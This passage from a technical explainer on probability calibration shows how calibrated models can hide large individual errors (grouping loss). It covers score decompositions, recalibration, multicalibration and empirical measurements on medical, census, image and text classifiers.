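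- "Individual calibration" often means calibration given the covariates. Levi and colleagues used it for a condition on the stated variance, which, as Pernot points out, tests only consistency.
- "Perfect calibration" was Guo and colleagues' name for confidence calibration, which is one of the weakest conditions for several classes. "Canonical calibration" is another name for auto-calibration.

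## How can a calibrated model be wrong about every individual?

Suppose a cancer-risk model predicts 0.6 for each of 1,000 patients, and 600 of them turn out to have cancer. The model is calibrated given the prediction. But the patients' records include a blood marker that the model doesn't use. All 500 patients with the marker have cancer, as do 100 of the 500 without it. The true risk is therefore 1.0 for patients with the marker and 0.2 for those without it, so the prediction is 40 percentage points too low for the first group and 40 points too high for the second.

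The example, apart from the marker, comes from *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022). The paper also collects passages from well-regarded textbooks and papers that treat calibrated probabilities as true probabilities. One textbook, for instance, defines well-calibrated probabilities as those that reflect the true likelihood of the event, but the calibrated probabilities in the example above don't do so for any patient.

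### Errors that cancel at a single prediction

The share of patients with cancer among those with a given prediction is the average of their true risks $Q(X)$. We can therefore write calibration given the prediction as

$$E[\,Q(X) - f(X) \mid f(X)\,] = 0.$$

Calibration requires the errors to average to zero among patients who receive the same prediction, but the individual errors can still be large. Here, half the patients have a risk 0.4 above the prediction and half have a risk 0.4 below it, so the average error is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0. The two groups need not be the same size. A prediction of 0.6 is also calibrated if 900 of the patients who receive it have a risk of 0.65 and the other 100 have a risk of 0.15. It is then 5 percentage points too low for the 900 and 45 points too high for the 100.

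Collecting more predictions and outcomes does not show whether a calibrated model is wrong about individuals. Among patients with a prediction of 0.6, the outcomes show only what share have cancer, and that share is 60% whether everyone's risk is 0.6 or half have a risk of 1.0 and half 0.2. In an example from *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), a forecaster who gives a calibrated 50% chance of heads may know that the coin is fair, or may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases.

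We can tell these cases apart by tossing each coin twice instead of once, which is why Johnson and colleagues train models on pairs of outcomes. If we could draw two independent outcomes for each patient, both would be cancer for 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 52% of patients, compared with 0.6² = 36% if everyone had a risk of 0.6. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of the true risks. Each patient has only one outcome, so the method suits problems like classifying ambiguous photographs, which several people can label independently.

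Calibrated forecasts that are wrong in this way are also easy to produce. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that every conditional probability of the outcome is calibrated, whatever it conditions on. If we sorted patients by the first letter of their surname and gave each patient the cancer rate for their letter, the predictions would be calibrated. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel, 2026) describes the two extremes of calibrated prediction. One uses all the relevant information in the covariates and equals $E[Y \mid X]$, and the other uses none of it and equals the overall mean $E[Y]$. Both have a perfect reliability diagram, as does every calibrated prediction between them.

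### Splitting the score into three losses

To measure this kind of error, we can split a proper score into parts. Write $C = E[Y \mid f(X)]$ for the observed frequency that goes with a prediction. For a calibrated model, $C$ is the prediction itself. Any forecast error is then the sum of three differences:

$$f - Y = (f - C) + (C - Q) + (Q - Y).$$

Now square both sides and average over all cases. The cross terms drop out, for two reasons. Among cases with the same covariates, $f$, $C$ and $Q$ are all fixed and $Y$ averages to $Q$, so any product with $(Q - Y)$ averages to zero. Among cases with the same prediction, $f$ and $C$ are fixed and $Q$ averages to $C$, so the product of $(f - C)$ and $(C - Q)$ averages to zero as well. Only the squares remain:

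$$E[(f-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(f-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

Calibration loss is the squared counterpart of the ECE, and a reliability diagram shows which predictions contribute to it. Grouping loss is the variance of the true probability $Q$ among cases with the same prediction, averaged over the predictions. Irreducible loss is what remains even when the forecaster predicts $Q$, because the outcome is still partly chance.

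For the cancer patients, the three parts are:

- Calibration loss: (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0.
- Grouping loss: ½ × (0.6 − 1.0)² + ½ × (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16.
- Irreducible loss: ½ × 1.0 × 0 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The total penalty is 0.24, which a direct calculation confirms. The prediction misses by 0.4 for the 60% of patients with cancer and by 0.6 for the 40% without, so the average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Two thirds of the penalty comes from ignoring the blood marker, and a calibration check doesn't detect that part.

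Meteorologists had long split the Brier score in a different way. They start from the score of the base-rate forecast, subtract a term for how much the observed frequencies $C$ vary across predictions ("resolution"), and add the calibration loss. Bröcker extended this decomposition from yes-or-no events to any finite number of outcomes and any strictly proper score. It does not include the true probability $Q$. In *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, Kull and Flach (2015) pointed out that no existing decomposition compared a model with the best possible model, and derived one that does. They had introduced the term "grouping loss" in earlier work for the loss from giving the same score to cases whose true probabilities differ.

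According to Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, Murphy and Winkler had already noticed in 1977 that a forecaster with no calibration loss in this sense can still be far from the true probabilities. Tasche suggests "information gap loss" as another name for the remaining loss, because it is the gap between the information in the covariates and the information that the score keeps.

For other proper scores, we replace the squared differences with a divergence $d(p,q)$, the extra expected penalty for stating $p$ when the truth is $q$. For log loss, the patients' total of 0.673 splits into 0 for calibration, 0.423 for grouping and 0.250 for chance, in proportions close to those for the squared error. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show that the grouping part of log loss is the conditional mutual information $I(Y; X \mid f(X))$, which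 measures how much information the covariates add about the outcome once we know the prediction.

### How far a calibrated forecast is from the truth

When $f$ is calibrated, its mean squared distance from the true probability has a simple form:

$$E[(f - Q)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Q) - \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The proof uses the law of total variance, which splits the variance of $Q$ into the average variance within groups of cases that share a prediction and the variance between the groups' means. In a calibrated model, each group's mean equals its prediction, so the average variance within groups is $E[(Q-f)^2]$ and the variance between their means is $\mathrm{Var}(f)$.

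In the rainy town, where the true chance of rain is 55% after a wet day and 15% after a dry one, $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$ is 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03. The base-rate forecaster always predicts 25%, so all of this variance is error. It equals the gap in expected Brier score between this forecaster and one who states the true probabilities.

The identity implies that a calibrated forecaster's predictions can never vary more than $Q$ does. (The exaggerating forecaster's predictions, 70% and 10%, had a variance of 0.0675, more than twice that of $Q$.) It also implies that, of two calibrated forecasters, the one whose predictions vary more is closer to $Q$ on average. This supports Gneiting and colleagues' advice to maximize sharpness subject to calibration, at least if we measure sharpness by the variance of the predictions. We usually can't calculate the distance itself from the identity, because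 we can compute $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ from the predictions but don't know $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$.

The same identity holds for numerical outcomes if we replace $Q$ with the true conditional mean. In Gatti's insurance example, with average costs of 2 for type A (half the customers), 6 for type B and 10 for type C (a quarter each), exactly five tariffs are calibrated given the prediction, one for each way of lumping customer types together and charging them their average cost. Gatti discusses the second and last tariffs in this table, and the others follow by the same reasoning:

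| Types lumped together | Price for A | Price for B | Price for C | Variance of prices | Mean squared distance from true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| B and C | 2 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| A and B | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 | 8.33 | 2.67 |
| A and C | 4.67 | 6 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 10.67 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 11 |

The last two columns always add up to 11, the variance of the true costs. Under the fourth tariff, type C customers pay less than type B customers even though they cost the most, so a calibrated tariff can rank people in the wrong order. In practice an insurer would be unlikely to group its cheapest and most expensive customers together, but the definition of calibration allows it.

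### Prediction intervals with the right coverage on average

Intervals can hide the same kind of error. The climatological forecaster in the four-forecaster simulation states $N(0,2)$ whatever the state $\mu$, so the 90% interval always runs from −2.33 to 2.33, because 1.645 × √2 = 2.33. With $\Phi$ again for the cumulative distribution function of $N(0,1)$, the chance that the interval contains the outcome in a given state is

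$$\Phi(2.33 - \mu) - \Phi(-2.33 - \mu).$$

| State $\mu$ | Chance that the 90% interval contains the outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |

Negative states give the same figures. The average over all states is 90%, as the forecaster promised. Statisticians call this average the marginal coverage and the figures in the table the conditional coverage. The interval contains the outcome too often when $\mu$ is between about −1.04 and 1.04, which happens in 70% of rounds, and not often enough in the other 30%. When $\mu$ is 2, nearly all the misses are outcomes above the interval.

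The ideal forecaster's interval, $\mu \pm 1.645$, covers 90% of outcomes in every state. The climatological interval misses far more than 10% of outcomes in extreme states, so it is least reliable in the states that matter most to someone preparing for extremes.

### Why optimal accuracy does not settle the matter

A calibrated model can have this fault even if its yes-or-no answers are as accurate as possible. The cancer model's answers are much less accurate than that. If we read 0.6 as "cancer", it is right about 60% of the patients, while a doctor who looked at the blood marker would be right about 90%.

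Perez-Lebel and colleagues disprove this with a simple construction. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a probability falls, so the true probabilities can move around freely as long as they stay on the same side as the prediction. Their example has a model that states only 0.2 or 0.7. With four equally large groups, the true probabilities could be as follows:

| Group | Prediction | True probability | Most likely answer |
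|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.35 | No |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | No |

The model is calibrated because the true probabilities 0.85 and 0.55 average to its prediction of 0.7, and 0.35 and 0.05 average to its prediction of 0.2. It gives the right answer in 75% of cases, and so would someone who knew all the true probabilities, because both would choose the same answers. But every prediction is 15 percentage points away from the true probability.

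Perez-Lebel and colleagues also build examples that look more like a neural network, in which the model is calibrated and has the best possible accuracy but gives the wrong probability for almost every case. The last layer of such a network typically reduces its description of a case to a weighted sum and turns that sum into a probability. Two cases can differ in ways that leave the sum unchanged, and the model then gives them the same probability. If the true probability goes up in one of these directions and down equally in the opposite one, the errors cancel at every value of the sum.

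Optimal accuracy limits how far a calibrated model's predictions can typically be from individuals' true probabilities. With optimal accuracy, the true probabilities behind a prediction $s$ above 0.5 must all lie between 0.5 and 1, so their variance is at most $(1-s)(s-0.5)$, which is never more than 0.0625. The 0.0625 limit also applies to predictions below 0.5. The typical error is then at most 25 points, so the cancer model, with its 40-point errors, could not have had optimal accuracy. But to use this bound we would have to know that no other model could be more accurate, and for real problems we rarely know this.

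### Why a good proper score does not settle it either

Proper scores penalize grouping loss, but they add it to irreducible loss and we see only the total, so we can't judge grouping loss from the score alone. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15. Its probabilities could be the best possible if the irreducible loss is close to 0.15, or poor if it is close to zero.

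Imagine three clinics that use the cancer model and where it gives every patient 0.6:

| True risks at the clinic | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 for half, 0.2 for half | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

The calibration check and the Brier score are the same at all three clinics, even though the model could not be better at the first and misses everything there is to know at the last.

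Proper scores are much more useful for comparing two models on the same cases. Irreducible loss is then equal for both, so any difference in their expected scores comes from calibration and grouping loss. At the second clinic, a model that used the blood marker would score 0.08, which would reveal the first model's grouping loss. But someone must first build that model, and comparing two models that both ignore the marker can't show whether it matters. Overall scores can also be hard to interpret. Bröcker points out that a well-informed but poorly calibrated forecaster may score better or worse than a less informed one, depending on which fault is larger.

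Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that the irreducible loss is also relative to the listed covariates, and that richer covariates can reduce it. Suppose a new genetic test divides the patients without the blood marker into two equal groups, with risks of 0.4 and 0. The irreducible loss falls from 0.08 to 0.06 and the grouping loss rises from 0.16 to 0.18, although neither the model's predictions nor the patients have changed. A model therefore has a definite grouping loss only relative to a stated list of covariates, which is how Dawid's objection to "true" probabilities applies here.

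### What recalibration leaves in place

Suppose the cancer model had originally given all 1,000 patients a risk of 0.8. Its Brier score would have been 0.28, made up of 0.04 for calibration, 0.16 for grouping and 0.08 for chance. Recalibration on enough held-out data would correct 0.8 to 0.6, which would remove the calibration term but leave the grouping and chance terms unchanged.

Recalibration also makes the forecast worse for half of the patients. The error in the predicted risk grows from 20 to 40 percentage points for patients with the blood marker, who are certain to have cancer, and shrinks from 60 to 40 points for the others. The average squared error in the risks falls from 0.20 to 0.16, so recalibration is still worthwhile on average.

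Recalibrating with a one-to-one function $g$ doesn't change grouping loss, which depends only on which cases share a prediction. Because $g$ sends different predictions to different values, patients share a value of $g(f(X))$ exactly when they share a value of $f(X)$. The groups are therefore the same, and so is the variance of $Q$ within each one. Platt scaling is one-to-one unless its fitted slope is zero, so except in that case it doesn't change grouping loss.

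Isotonic regression can give several neighbouring scores the same value, which makes the groups larger. For this case Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{GL}(g(f)) = \mathrm{GL}(f) + E[\,\mathrm{Var}(C \mid g(f))\,],$$

where GL is the grouping loss under squared error. The added term cannot be negative, so no function of the prediction alone can ever reduce grouping loss. It is zero if the merged scores had the same observed frequency anyway. If $g$ merges two equally common scores whose frequencies are 0.5 and 0.7, it adds 0.01 to the grouping loss of those cases. When Perez-Lebel and colleagues recalibrated image classifiers with isotonic regression, the calibration loss practically vanished while their estimates of grouping loss barely moved.

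Kull and Flach work through a small example in which a model has all three kinds of loss. There are eight cases, of which five are positive. The true probability is 1 for two of the cases and 0.5 for the other six. Model 1 gives 0.9 to the first four cases, including the two certain ones, and 0.3 to the rest. Model 2 gives 0.9 and 0.4 to the same groups. The observed frequencies are 0.75 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so perfect recalibration turns both models into the same one:

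| Predictions for the two groups | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| Model 2: 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.235 |
| Either model after recalibration: 0.75 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.219 |

(Kull and Flach sum the squared errors for both classes, which doubles all of these figures.) The remaining 0.031 comes from the first group, where two cases with a true probability of 1 get the same prediction as two with a true probability of 0.5. A model can remove it only by giving the two pairs different predictions, which requires the covariate that distinguishes them.

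Sometimes recalibration is enough to correct a model. Changing the exaggerated 70% and 10% in the rainy town to 55% and 15% gives the true probability on every day, because that forecaster already gave the two kinds of day different predictions. In general, grouping loss is zero exactly when all cases with the same prediction have the same true probability. Tasche therefore warns that the common practice of building a score and then calibrating it can lose accuracy unless the score ranks cases in the same order as their true probabilities.

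The same limit applies to decisions. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that if a decision may depend only on a model's score, the best rule is to recalibrate the score and then compare it with the threshold that the costs and benefits imply. If a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the risk of cancer is above 50%, this rule sends all 1,000 patients for one, including the 500 whose risk is 20%. No rule that uses only the score can separate those 500 from the rest.

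## Why must a check use covariates and predictions together?

Grouping cases by covariates alone can catch errors that depend on the covariates and that grouping by prediction misses, but it misses other errors. For a rain forecaster, this check would compare the average forecast in each season with the share of wet days, ignoring which forecast each day received. The same kind of check would catch the cancer model's error, because its average prediction is 0.6 for patients with the blood marker, all of whom have cancer.

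Suppose it rains in a town on half the days, whatever the season, and a forecaster simply alternates between 20% and 80%:

| Season | Wet share, 20% forecasts | Wet share, 80% forecasts | Mean forecast | Wet share, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Winter | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The mean forecast is right in both seasons, and in any other group of days where the two forecasts are equally common. But every forecast is off by 30 percentage points. A reliability diagram would show this, and the ECE is 0.3. The expected Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

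This can happen even when the outcome is partly predictable. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) construct a predictor that passes a covariate check of this kind for a whole collection of simple rules. Yet the event happens half the time at every predicted value, so someone who sees only the prediction can do no better than guess. One rule in the collection has a correlation of at least 1/2 with the outcome, and a yes-or-no rule with a correlation of 1/2 is right 75% of the time.

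### How far the two kinds of error can differ

Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, proved that either kind of error can be large while the other is zero. For a model's confidence $s$ and a variable $V$, such as a patient's age, they define the variable-based calibration error as

$$\mathrm{VECE} = E\big[\,|P(\text{correct} \mid V) - E[s \mid V]|\,\big].$$

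This is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence among cases with the same $V$. $V$ may be one of the model's inputs, a variable not given to the model, or several variables together. If $V$ is the confidence itself, the formula gives the usual ECE.

With $K$ classes, some classifiers have an ECE of zero and a VECE of $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1{2K}$, and others have the reverse. The nonzero value is 0.25 for two classes and 0.45 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as $K$ grows.

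Both constructions start from the fact that confidence, as the largest of $K$ probabilities, lies between $1/K$ and 1. The midpoint of this range is $\gamma = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1{2K}$. To hide errors from the ECE, give every case a confidence of $\gamma$, and let the accuracy be 1 for the half of cases with low $V$ and $1/K$ for the half with high $V$. To hide errors from the VECE, let the accuracy be $\gamma$ everywhere, and give half the cases at each $V$ a confidence of $1/K$ and the other half a confidence of 1. For two classes:

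| Construction | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | VECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the ECE | 75% for all | 100% if $V$ is low, 50% if high | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hidden from the VECE | 50% for half, 100% for half | 75% for all | 0.25 | 0 |

(Kelly and Smyth spread the confidences over narrow bands, so their errors approach these values as the bands shrink.)

These figures are not upper limits. The cancer model has only two classes and an ECE of zero, but its error by blood marker is 0.4. This exceeds the 0.25 that the first construction gives for two classes because the cancer model is right about only 20% of the patients without the marker, whereas accuracy in the first construction never falls below the chance level of $1/K$. The ECE in the second construction could also rise to 0.5, with the VECE still zero, if the model were always right at 50% confidence and right half the time at 100%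 confidence.

The two errors are equal if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence and at every value of $V$, or underconfident at all of them. The gaps between accuracy and confidence then all have the same sign, so they don't cancel, and both errors equal the difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence. Kelly and Smyth saw this in several models before recalibration. After recalibration the two errors tend to differ, because once mean confidence matches overall accuracy, the remaining gaps can't all have the same sign and may cancel when a check averages them.

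The result also depends on whether we check the probability of rain or the confidence in the predicted outcome. The alternating forecaster's mean probability of rain is right in each season. But a 20% chance of rain is an 80% confidence in dry weather, so this forecaster is 80% confident every day and right on half the days, which gives a VECE by season of 0.3.

### Passing both checks and failing the joint one

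Running both checks is better than running either, but some errors pass both. Suppose town A lies to the east of a mountain range and town B to the west. West wind brings rain to B and leaves A drier, and east wind does the reverse. Both winds are equally common. A forecaster says 40% in east wind and 60% in west wind, for both towns. The table gives the share of days that are actually wet:

| | East wind, forecast 40% | West wind, forecast 60% | Average |
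|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Town B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 40% | 60% | 50% |

The column averages match the forecasts, so the forecaster is calibrated given the prediction. The row averages match the mean forecast of 50%, so checking by town reveals no error either. But all four cells are off by 20 points. In town A, the forecaster even gives the higher forecast on the drier days, and the expected Brier score there is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 50%.

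A standard model can produce exactly this table. Logistic regression adds up one effect for each covariate and turns the sum into a probability. If we fit it to plenty of data on town and wind, without a term for their combination, it will predict 40% and 60% in both towns. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022) explain why in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*. In logistic regression and related models, the errors on the training data sum to zero when we weight them by any covariate in the model. The average forecast must therefore be right for each town and for each wind, and the table shows the only forecasts of this additive form that meet that requirement. For such a model, passing a check of group averages on the training data is no evidence of quality, because the fitting procedure guarantees it.

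Fissler and colleagues recommend checking at least the overall average error, the error weighted by each single covariate, and the error weighted by the prediction. With unlimited data, the forecasts in the table pass all three checks. As a further step, the paper mentions weighting the error by combinations of covariates, and combining town and wind would expose the problem.

The two separate checks can miss many more patterns of error as the number of groups grows. With $G$ groups and $S$ forecast values, there are $GS$ cells, but the checks impose only $G + S - 1$ independent conditions on them. That leaves $(G-1)(S-1)$ independent patterns of error that neither check can detect. There is one such pattern for two towns and two forecasts, the checkerboard in the table, and there are 81 for ten groups and ten forecast values.

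### Three conditions on the residual

We can write all three checks in the same form. Let $R = Y - f(X)$ be the residual, the outcome minus the prediction. Each check multiplies $R$ by a weight and tests whether the average is zero. The checks differ in what the weight may depend on:

| Weight depends on | Condition | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction | $E[w(f(X))\,R] = 0$ for every function $w$ | Calibration given the prediction |
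| The covariates | $E[c(X)\,R] = 0$ for every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$ | Multiaccuracy |
| Both | $E[c(X)\,w(f(X))\,R] = 0$ for every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every $w$ | Multicalibration |

$\mathcal{C}$ is a chosen collection of functions of the covariates. Typically each function equals 1 inside some group and 0 outside it, and one of the groups is the whole population. The average residual must then be zero, so the conditions require the residual to be uncorrelated with the weights.

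The first line amounts to calibration, as an example shows. Let $w$ be 1 for forecasts of 60% and 0 for all others. The average of $w(f(X))R$ is then the share of days with a 60% forecast times the mean residual on those days, so it is zero only if 60% of those days are wet. Gatti proves that the first condition is equivalent to calibration given the prediction, and that the second becomes calibration given the covariates if $\mathcal{C}$ contains every function of $X$ (apart from technical conditions on the averages).

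*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a fairness requirement. The concern was a lender that assigns every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying. Its predictions are calibrated within the group but hurt the members who are likely to repay. The remedy is to include many overlapping groups in $\mathcal{C}$, so that the qualified members form a group of their own if the data can identify them. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the third line, with a tolerance, as a general formula that gives multiaccuracy when $w = 1$ and calibration when $c = 1$. One of the intermediate versions it studies adds only the prediction itself as a weight. Unlike multiaccuracy, this version rules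 out overconfidence within the groups.

For the two towns, let $c$ be 1 in A and −1 in B, and let $w$ be 1 for a forecast of 40% and −1 for 60%:

| Town and forecast | Mean residual | $c$ | $w$ | $c \times w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 40% | +0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, 60% | −0.2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B, 40% | −0.2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| B, 60% | +0.2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The residuals average to zero when weighted by $c$ alone or by $w$ alone. When weighted by the product $c \times w$, they average 0.2, the full size of the error, because the product has the same sign as the residual in every row.

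*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls the combination of the first two conditions "calibrated multiaccuracy" and places it between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. It is much easier to achieve than multicalibration, and it gives a guarantee that neither condition gives alone. Casacuberta and colleagues show that if we read every prediction above 50% as "yes" and every other as "no", the answers are at least as accurate overall as any yes-or-no rule in $\mathcal{C}$.

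However, the guarantee applies only to the population as a whole. Across the two towns, the forecaster's answers are right on 60% of days, compared with 50% for any rule that uses only the town. But in town A they are right on 40% of days, while always answering "rain" would be right on 50%. A multicalibrated forecaster would be calibrated within each town, so it could not do worse than a constant answer in either.

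### Why the prediction matters if the covariates determine it

It may seem odd to condition on the prediction as well as the covariates, because the model computes the prediction from them. Once we know all of $X$, the prediction adds nothing:

$$E[Y \mid X, f(X)] = E[Y \mid X].$$

Grouping days by town and wind reveals all four errors, without also grouping by forecast. More generally, if $\mathcal{C}$ contains every function of $X$, it already contains every product $c(X)\,w(f(X))$, so the second and third conditions are the same.

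The prediction matters when the check uses only part of the covariates. Let $V$ be that part, here the town. Grouping by town alone finds no miscalibration, but grouping by town and forecast finds all of it, because the wind can be inferred from the forecast. In general, $E[Y \mid V, f(X)]$ can differ from $E[Y \mid V]$ because the prediction carries information about the covariates that the check left out. Similarly, the alternating forecaster's prediction depends on whether the day is odd or even in the sequence, not on the season.

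Coarse groups have the same effect as missing covariates. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for patients aged 60 to 64 and 30% for those aged 65 to 69, but the true risk is 20% for everyone in their sixties. If the two age groups are equally large, a check by decade finds no error because the mean prediction is also 20%. Splitting the decade by prediction shows that the model underestimates risk for the younger group and overestimates it for the older one.

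Most practical checks are partial in one of these ways. Fissler and colleagues note that testing all functions of the covariates is usually not feasible, except in cases such as when the covariates are categorical and have few enough combinations to check each one.

Adding the prediction to a check helps only if the prediction varies with the covariates that the check leaves out. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each case has $k$ yes-or-no covariates that behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. Whether the number of "yes" values is odd or even determines the outcome. With two or more covariates, a constant prediction of 50% is multicalibrated for groups defined by any single covariate, because knowing one of them leaves the outcome at even odds. But all the covariates together determine the outcome, so the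 prediction is off by 50 percentage points in every case. The cancer model also gives every patient the same prediction, so grouping patients by age and prediction is the same as grouping them by age alone. The check can find the effect of the blood marker only if it includes the marker or something related to it.

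## How much miscalibration do prediction-only checks miss in practice?

Across the models tested, the error that prediction-only checks miss in a typical case ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. Most of the measurements date from 2023 and concern models that are now old, but they cover medical and census records, photographs, short texts and molecules.

### Age, education and review length

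Kelly and Smyth recalibrated five classifiers using only the models' predictions. They then sorted the test cases into ten equal bins by confidence to compute the usual expected calibration error (ECE), and again by a variable such as age to compute the variable-based error (VECE).

One of the models, a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease, was trained and tested on 70,000 patient records. After Platt scaling, its ECE was only 0.74% and its reliability diagram lay almost on the diagonal, but its calibration error measured by age was 2.04%. The model was underconfident by five points or more for younger patients and overconfident for older ones.

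| Model | Variable | ECE | Error by variable | Error expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | Age | 0.74% | 2.04% | 0.9% |
| Income above $50,000 | Age | 1.65% | 9.59% | 0.9% |
| Response to bank marketing | Age | 2.38% | 2.83% | 0.7% |
| Yelp reviews | Length | 1.73% | 0.37% | 0.3% |
| Photographs in ten classes | Human reaction time | 0.80% | 1.12% | 0.7% |

The last column gives a rough estimate of the error by variable that a perfectly calibrated model would show, because accuracy in a finite bin differs slightly from its true value. For a bin of $m$ cases and an accuracy of $a$, the average difference is about $0.8\sqrt{a(1-a)/m}$. The first row assumes an accuracy of 75%. By this standard, the cardiovascular model's ECE is effectively zero, and its error by age is about twice what chance would produce. The errors for Yelp and the photographs are close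 to chance.

The income model has by far the largest gap. It is a small network that uses 1994 census records to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. Before recalibration, its confidence was almost 100% for everybody and its accuracy was 79%, so the ECE and the error by age were both 20.67%. Recalibration cut the ECE to 1.65% but left the error by age at 9.59%, because the network's confidence was still nearly the same at every age, while its accuracy was much lower for people around 50 than for the young and the old. At the worst age, confidence and accuracy differed by about 23 points.

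In this respect, the network resembles the base-rate forecaster in the rainy town. Its error was larger by years of education (9.95%) than by age, and it was 7.94% by weekly working hours. By capital gains it was only 1.50%, so someone who checked only that variable would have found almost no miscalibration.

The Yelp model is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a 2018 language model, and classifies reviews as positive or negative with 98% accuracy. Kelly and Smyth checked its calibration against several variables derived from the text, including length and the share of very common words, and found no error above 0.37%. The ECE was larger, so the ordinary check found more miscalibration than the check by variable. But length and word counts describe a review only crudely, and the model could still be overconfident about, say, sarcastic reviews.

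*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) uses another method to look for hidden error in tabular data. A predicted probability $p$ implies an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. For the cancer model from earlier, which gives everyone 0.6, this is 0.24. The actual average is 0.16 for patients with the blood marker and 0.32 for those without it, so a second model that uses the marker can predict the first model's squared error more accurately than $p(1-p)$ does.

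The paper tested this on two standard datasets, on credit default and bank marketing, with six kinds of classifier and four kinds of error-predicting model. Across model types and subgroups, the error-predicting model's advantage corresponded to the classifier's multicalibration error (its miscalibration within groups). However, this test can't detect miscalibration where the classifier predicts 50%, because the squared error is then 0.25 whatever happens, which leaves nothing for the error-predicting model to predict.

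### Image and text classifiers on unfamiliar data

It is hard to say in advance which variables matter for photographs, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues let an algorithm search for them. They sorted images into 15 bins by the network's confidence. Within each bin, they trained a decision tree on half the images to separate those the network labels correctly from those it gets wrong. The tree's inputs are the values in the network's last internal layer. They then compared the network's accuracy between the tree's groups on the other half of the images.

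If a network classifies 70% of the images in a bin correctly, but 60% in one half of the bin and 80% in the other, the grouping loss in that bin is at least 0.1² = 0.01. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract the contributions of chance and bin width. The result is a lower bound because the true probabilities can also vary within each of the tree's groups.

They applied this to 15 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and to larger versions of many of them. The test images came from three sources: ordinary ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur, noise or snow, and ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object as paintings, toys, tattoos or origami. They also tested how well BART, a language model, assigns Yahoo Answers questions to topics, using the five topics it had been fine-tuned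 on and five new ones.

| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss before recalibration | Grouping loss after recalibration (at least) | Typical hidden error (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, ordinary photographs | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 4 points |
| ConvNeXt Large, mixed corruptions | 40.1% | 0.002 | 0.016 | 13 points |
| ConvNeXt Large, snow | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.031 | 18 points |
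| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-R | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.060 | 24 points |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.039 | 20 points |
| AlexNet, ImageNet-R | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.003 | 5 points |
| BART, familiar topics | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | none found |
| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 12 points |

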